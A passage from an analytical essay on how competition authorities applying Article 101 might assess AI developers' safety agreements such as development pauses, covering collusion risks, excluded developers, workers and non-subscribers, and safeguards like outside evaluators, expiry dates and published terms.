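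The pause would still fail the test of full compensation. Even if all the damage and all the subscribers were in the EU, which has about 450 million people, the subscribers' share would be around €440 million against harm of €1.5 billion.

### What an authority would catch

Whatever it made of the probabilities, an authority applying Article 101 would have good grounds to act against several kinds of collusion that could develop under a safety agreement:

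- **Price talk.** Felstead gives the example of two developers that agree not to sell their safest models below a certain price, so that they can afford more safety research. This is price fixing, whatever they do with the money.
- **Dividing customers.** One developer might leave businesses to a rival in return for having consumers to itself, supposedly to avoid duplicating safety work.
- **Needless secrecy.** Developers that want to use the soft safe harbour must set their standard through a transparent process. They could keep the details of an attack confidential, but not the rules for joining or passing a test.
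- **Closed membership.** An authority could object if the leading developers shared important warnings or test methods among themselves and refused to admit a smaller competitor.
- **A ceiling on safety.** Developers may agree on a minimum, but a promise to do no more than the minimum would repeat the carmakers' offence.

These rules can be applied without estimating the chance of catastrophe, so they are more useful than the fair-share condition for spotting collusion. A sincere pause can fail a full-compensation test because most of the people it benefits are not subscribers. Under a society-wide test, the members of an insincere pause can get it approved if they persuade the authority to accept an inflated probability of catastrophe.

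An authority still has to find out about the conduct before it can apply these tests. In March 2025 the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose members include Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, announced an agreement on sharing information. According to Felstead, very few details of how it works are public. This makes the agreement hard for outsiders to check, though it isn't evidence of anything improper.

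### What an authority would miss

Effects on **displaced workers** count only if the workers are also subscribers, or if subscribers are willing to pay to help them. If better models replace translators, a pause gives those translators three more months of income and time to retrain. If a common test makes businesses trust AI sooner, translators may lose their jobs earlier.

**Shut-out developers** get some protection from the membership rules, but those rules don't prevent the harm that an agreement open to everyone can do. A start-up that spends €10 million a month and has €25 million in the bank cannot survive a three-month pause if its income depends on releasing its first model. A large company can keep selling its existing models. Even if it sincerely supports the pause on safety grounds, it could end up with one fewer competitor.

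**People with no say** include the 7.9 billion people in the example who do not subscribe. They receive almost 99% of the expected benefit, but under full compensation that benefit counts only to the extent that subscribers care about them. The same rule would ignore most of the harm if the agreement hurt them, for instance by delaying a cheap tutoring system for countries with few teachers. A society-wide test would count both the benefit and the harm, but the developers would still be the ones choosing the agreement.

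### Would extra safeguards help?

Outside evaluators would be the most useful safeguard against a false alarm. If developers can declare a danger themselves, they can do so when chips are scarce or a model is behind schedule. An evaluator with access to the models could check whether the danger exists and whether a fix is under way. This works only if developers cannot respond to an unwelcome result by cutting off the evaluator's access or funding, or by switching to a more agreeable one. Evaluators could also verify that every developer is keeping to the pause, so that rivals would not have to inspect one another.

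Open membership suits incident reports and tests, because each additional member makes the warnings more complete. It suits a pause less well, because a pause that covers the whole industry is more likely to work but leaves customers with no other supplier. Exempting small developers would protect them and preserve some competition, provided their models were too weak to pose the same danger. The exemption should then depend on what a model can do and not on the size of the company, since a small company can build a dangerous model.

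An expiry date limits the harm if the developers are wrong. Each extra month costs subscribers €500 million, so on the figures above, extending the pause is worthwhile only if that month reduces the chance of catastrophe by at least 0.001 points. The pause should end automatically unless the evaluators find that the danger remains. If the members can renew it by a vote, they may keep finding reasons to do so, as some crisis cartels did.

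If AI developers published the terms of an agreement, customers, workers and excluded developers could challenge it before it took effect, as objectors to Australia's soft plastics scheme did. The developers could publish what triggers a pause, who decides and when it ends, while withholding instructions for exploiting a flaw. They may be reluctant, because a customer's lawyer could use the published terms as written proof of an agreement in a US lawsuit. They would have more reason to publish if doing so gave them some protection from lawsuits, as authorisation does in Australia.
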